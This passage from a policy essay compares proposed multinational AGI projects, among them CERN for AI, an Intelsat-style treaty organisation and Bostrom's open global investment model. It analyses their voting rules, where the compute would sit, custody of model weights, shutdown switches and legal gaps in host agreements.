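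MAGIC is now mainly of historical interest because the chips planned for the European Future AI Initiative would exceed its training limit in under three days.

### Projects without the United States or China

The "CERN for AI" that Petropoulos and colleagues designed would start with EU and associated European countries, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Each country would have one representative on a board. Voting power would depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would approve large increases in scale and decide how widely to release models, while an executive director would run the institution day to day. Two panels of outside experts would advise and audit, but neither could stop a training run. In an emergency, the director would probably make that decision.

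The institution would publish the weights of its safer models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the weights of the most dangerous ones to itself, selling only access to those models.

The board could also suspend a member's voting rights, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it for acts such as passing technology to outsiders. Expulsion would be a weak penalty for a host, because the machines would still be on its soil.

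*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little to reach the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. A country that relied on foreign models could lose access to them or have its data copied, and one that avoided them could fall behind.

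The blueprint proposes a partnership with a few core facilities that would rely as little as possible on compute owned by foreigners or located outside member states. It projects that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028. It assumes, only for illustration, that the partnership would license its models. The blueprint mainly makes the case for building a facility, and it leaves most questions of governance to the founders, including the legal form, the voting rules and who could halt the work.

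Leicht (2026) proposes a jointly run AI project in *The Moonshot*, written just after the US export-control decision in June that cut off access to two Anthropic models. The core members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. A company-like body would run the project with mostly public money, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it. The offices and data centres would be in several countries, partly so that no single host could endanger the whole project.

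Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, more than ten times the estimate for "CERN for AI". More than half would pay for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them, roughly what one leading American lab has planned. Leicht warns that the computing figures "might be off by a lot".

A government that left early would lose the money it had put in. This would deter a host less than a member with no data centre, because a host could give up its shares and try to keep the chips. Leicht considers the project the only real route to independence if the United States becomes an unreliable supplier, but does not expect governments to pay for it.

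### What Intelsat did

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a precedent for a joint project in which one country holds most of the votes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes its history. In 1962 the US Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements.

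The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. It brought in partners because it wanted to win over other countries in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and because the system needed ground stations abroad.

Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Its share could shrink as other countries joined, but not below 50.5%.

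Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American vote plus another 12.5% of the vote. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block a budget indefinitely. The United States still always needed the support of at least one other member. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

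The partners gained a good deal:

- They received satellite service and a return on their capital.
- They had free access to the project's inventions and technical data.
- Their companies won contracts in proportion to their country's investment, provided that price and quality were competitive.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of the business, and the end of the Cold War weakened the United States' reason for supporting the system. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

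Intelsat's record is good evidence that a dominant country will share some control when it wants partners. It is much weaker evidence about host states, because Intelsat's satellites were in orbit, where no host's police could reach them, and members could own the ground stations on their own territory. The United States also expected its technical lead to shrink, which made it easier to promise its partners more power later. Forethought notes that a country whose lead was growing might be less willing to make that promise.

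### Who would control an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an AI project modelled on Intelsat and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the supply of AI chips. China and other countries could join later.

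Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Countries that observed the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models even if they did not join. Countries that did not observe it would lose all AI-related trade. One or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, would build the models under contract.

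The United States would own 52% of the organisation, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that observed the rules, and other states and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. States would vote in proportion to their ownership, and companies would have no votes.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any major decision because everyone else together holds only 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, because only five would remain. Four of the smaller founders would together hold about 7.5% of the organisation on average, so the rule gives them far more influence than their shares do.

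The nine founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, and could outvote all the other countries combined if they agreed. If a founder with even 1% of the votes disagreed, the other eight would need votes from outside their group.

The draft treaty omits the rule about six founders. Without it, opponents of a decision that the United States wanted would need more than 33.3 of the 48 percentage points that it does not hold. The text also leaves open whether shares without votes count towards the total, which could change the result completely:

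| Shares that count towards the total | Total | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52% |
| All except the 23 points that nobody has bought yet or that companies hold | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% |

On the second reading, the United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes and could amend the treaty alone until other countries had bought more than one percentage point. The third reading is also possible, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, and many of the countries sharing the reserved 10% would not be members. Intelsat's rule was safer for the partners because it required a fixed share in addition to the American vote.

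The treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the developer, deploying a model and releasing its weights. It does not mention starting a training run, moving weights between sites or stopping a running system. If these were ordinary decisions, the United States could refuse to stop a system that every other member wanted to stop. A safety policy, which members would adopt by a two-thirds vote, could close this gap.

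### Half the chips in the United States

Half of the organisation's compute would be in the United States, where electricity is generally cheaper and new power supplies are easier to build than in most of the other founding countries. Those countries would host the other half. Forethought recognises that the United States might seize its half once the project had built AGI. The leaders of all nine founders would therefore have access to shutdown switches, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

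The plan does not specify how many founders it takes to use a switch. If one is enough, New Zealand could halt the whole project alone. If all nine must agree, the United States could block a shutdown meant to restrain it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) mainly argues for a different kind of project, but includes a safeguard that would help here. Several countries would regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived.

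In one possible design, the eight founders other than the United States would each send a daily message, and the American data centres would need at least three of these messages each day to keep running. The machines would therefore stay on if five countries stopped sending, but shut down if six did. No single partner could halt the project, and the United States would have no vote on a shutdown.

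Like any host, the United States could still try to disable the switches on its territory or copy the weights from running chips. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also says that Washington probably would not accept the switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their ownership shares, the eight partners would have about 22% (15 ÷ 67). Destroying these would slow the United States but leave it with most of the chips.

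The half of the compute outside the United States may protect the partners better. Eight founders would be more than enough to decrypt a stored copy of the model, so they could run it without American help. But that would create two rival projects with the same model, and the United States could stop selling chips to the partners' project.

The US government could also pressure the project without touching the data centres. If an American company built the models, it would have no immunity from American law. Bostrom points out that the Defense Production Act lets the government force companies to accept and prioritize its orders. Export controls might stop the company from sending a new model to the other founders. The treaty would need to limit these powers as well as protect the premises.

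### Widely held companies instead of a treaty organisation

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies and encourage investors around the world, including foreign governments, to buy their shares. The companies would operate under the host state's law. If regulation proved too slow, the host state could place officials inside a company or set up a board to monitor it continuously.

Foreign investors would want protection against the host country taking over the company. The company could keep some data centres and copies of its weights abroad, and treaties could protect foreign shareholders. Powerful people in the host country would also own shares, giving them a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Multinational companies have long done something similar in countries with weak courts by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors.

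The company in State D could sue such a business in the ordinary way, but State D's government might like the arrangement less. Its influence would depend on how many voting shares it could afford, and most of the tax on profits would go to the country where the AI company was registered. Bostrom accepts that other countries might therefore prefer an Intelsat-style body and might also see it as more legitimate.

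| Design | Legal form | Location of compute | Custody of weights | Voting | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Treaty body | One site in a neutral country | The facility | Not set | Work stops if models are not proven safe; no named judge |
| CERN for AI | EU joint undertaking | Several member states | Public, licensed or kept inside, depending on risk | Partly by investment | Board can refuse to scale up; no emergency rule |
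| Bridge-power blueprint | Left to founders | A few core sites, mainly in member states | Left to founders | Left to founders | Not set |
| The Moonshot | Company-like body with public funding | Several member states | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Intelsat for AGI | Treaty organisation | Half in the US, half in other founding states | Divided among founders in encrypted form | By ownership | Switches for all founders, missing from the draft treaty |
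| Open global investment | Companies under national law | Host state and other countries | The company | By shares | Host government, and perhaps a group of other states |

### Is a joint facility desirable?

The case for a jointly run facility depends partly on what it would replace. Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by the United States alone, by regulated companies or by the UN. A single developer with a clear lead could pause for several months at a dangerous point without a rival overtaking it.

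This argument does not apply to the projects without the United States or China. They would give their members more independence but add a competitor to the race. Even Forethought's version would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so it could bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts that risk in return for more control over when to stop.

A common objection is that governments are slow. Bostrom expects a treaty organisation to take a long time to set up and doubts that it could keep pace with a company. Intelsat partly answers this objection. The United States and its partners signed the interim agreements within two years of the 1962 law and launched a satellite eight months later. They were quick because few states took part and they postponed the hardest questions. The permanent agreements took four years to negotiate and bring into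 force.

Once a facility is open, governments can delegate some decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep governments out of hiring and other daily decisions, but this would not prevent a long dispute over whether to release a powerful model.

Leaks are harder to address. A joint facility would employ people from many countries, and Bostrom worries that diplomatic protection could make spying harder to prevent. Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate the computers, monitor staff and threaten prison for anyone who revealed secrets. They cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, which employed 130,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from the public. Soviet spies still obtained bomb designs from it. The threat of prison would also have no force unless the treaty let a national court try staff for leaks.

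Petropoulos and colleagues would keep sensitive work in separate, secure teams. This should mean fewer people can reach the weights, but Urenco lost its centrifuge designs through a single employee of a subcontractor. Forethought concedes that involving more countries could make a joint project harder to secure than a national one, though government involvement might make it more secure than private companies.

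A monopoly on the most capable AI would also give its owners enormous power. Forethought replies that each government in a coalition would demand protection from the others, and that would-be autocrats are unlikely to lead most of the member democracies at once. This is a good argument for shared control, but it fits poorly with giving one country 52% of the votes.

Bostrom would split power between a company and its host government so that each could resist the other. Shareholders abroad would also have some say, whereas a project owned only by the US government would exclude about 96% of the world's population. But rich investors would have the most votes, and the host government could still change the law.

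The great powers may refuse to take part. Bostrom describes the prospect of the United States, China and others closing their own projects in favour of a joint one as "quite remote". Forethought argues that Washington would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from joining. US allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that chipmakers need, especially those from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought admits that many of these demands look unrealistic today, but they would become more plausible if leaders came to believe that AI was about to improve extremely quickly.

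A coalition that leaves out the United States and China doesn't need either country to agree to join, but both could still influence the project. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership they propose would depend on American chips. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to cut off access to ASML's chipmaking machines if the United States blocked chip sales, but calls this a "highly risky bet" because it would use up leverage that members might need elsewhere.

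Bostrom adds that great powers willing to join a project set up by treaty might also accept a company whose shares they could buy. China might still prefer an organisation run by governments to a company based in the United States.

### What the designs leave out

Of these designs, only Forethought's comes with a draft treaty, and the draft covers few of the subjects that host agreements normally settle.

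| Design | Host law | Immunity | Liability to outsiders | Inspection | Withdrawal by a host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | No rule | No rule | No rule | Members check one another's training bans | No rule |
| CERN for AI | EU law, through its legal form | No rule beyond the EU's own | No rule | Expert boards audit the institution | Members can expel a state; no rule for losing its site |
| Bridge-power blueprint | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
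| The Moonshot | No rule | No rule | No rule | Government liaison teams, but no inspectors | Leavers lose their investment |
| Draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI | No rule | No rule | No rule | Oversight of members' own large training runs | No rule |
| Open global investment | Host law applies | None | Ordinary company law | Host government | Assets abroad and treaty protection |

Without an immunity clause, the organisation's immunity would vary between founding states. In the United States, it would depend largely on whether the President designated the organisation under the 1945 statute on international organisations. The US government, which would host half the chips, could therefore decide how far American courts could hear claims against the project. The company in State D would have no tribunal to hear its claim, and its best option might be to sue the business that built the model.

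The draft treaty's oversight clause applies to members that train their own large models. Nobody outside the organisation would have a right to inspect the joint project, even though it would have the most capable models. The organisation would also have to approve its members' training runs, which is another reason to put the inspectors in a separate body.

The draft has no exit clause, but a host might still be able to leave. Under the general law of treaties, a state can normally leave a treaty without such a clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. The United States could argue that it had this right because the draft's text describes the arrangement as interim. The draft would make the organisation the owner of its models, but it does not specify who would keep the chips, how quickly a departing host must delete its copy of the weights,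 or who would verify the deletion.
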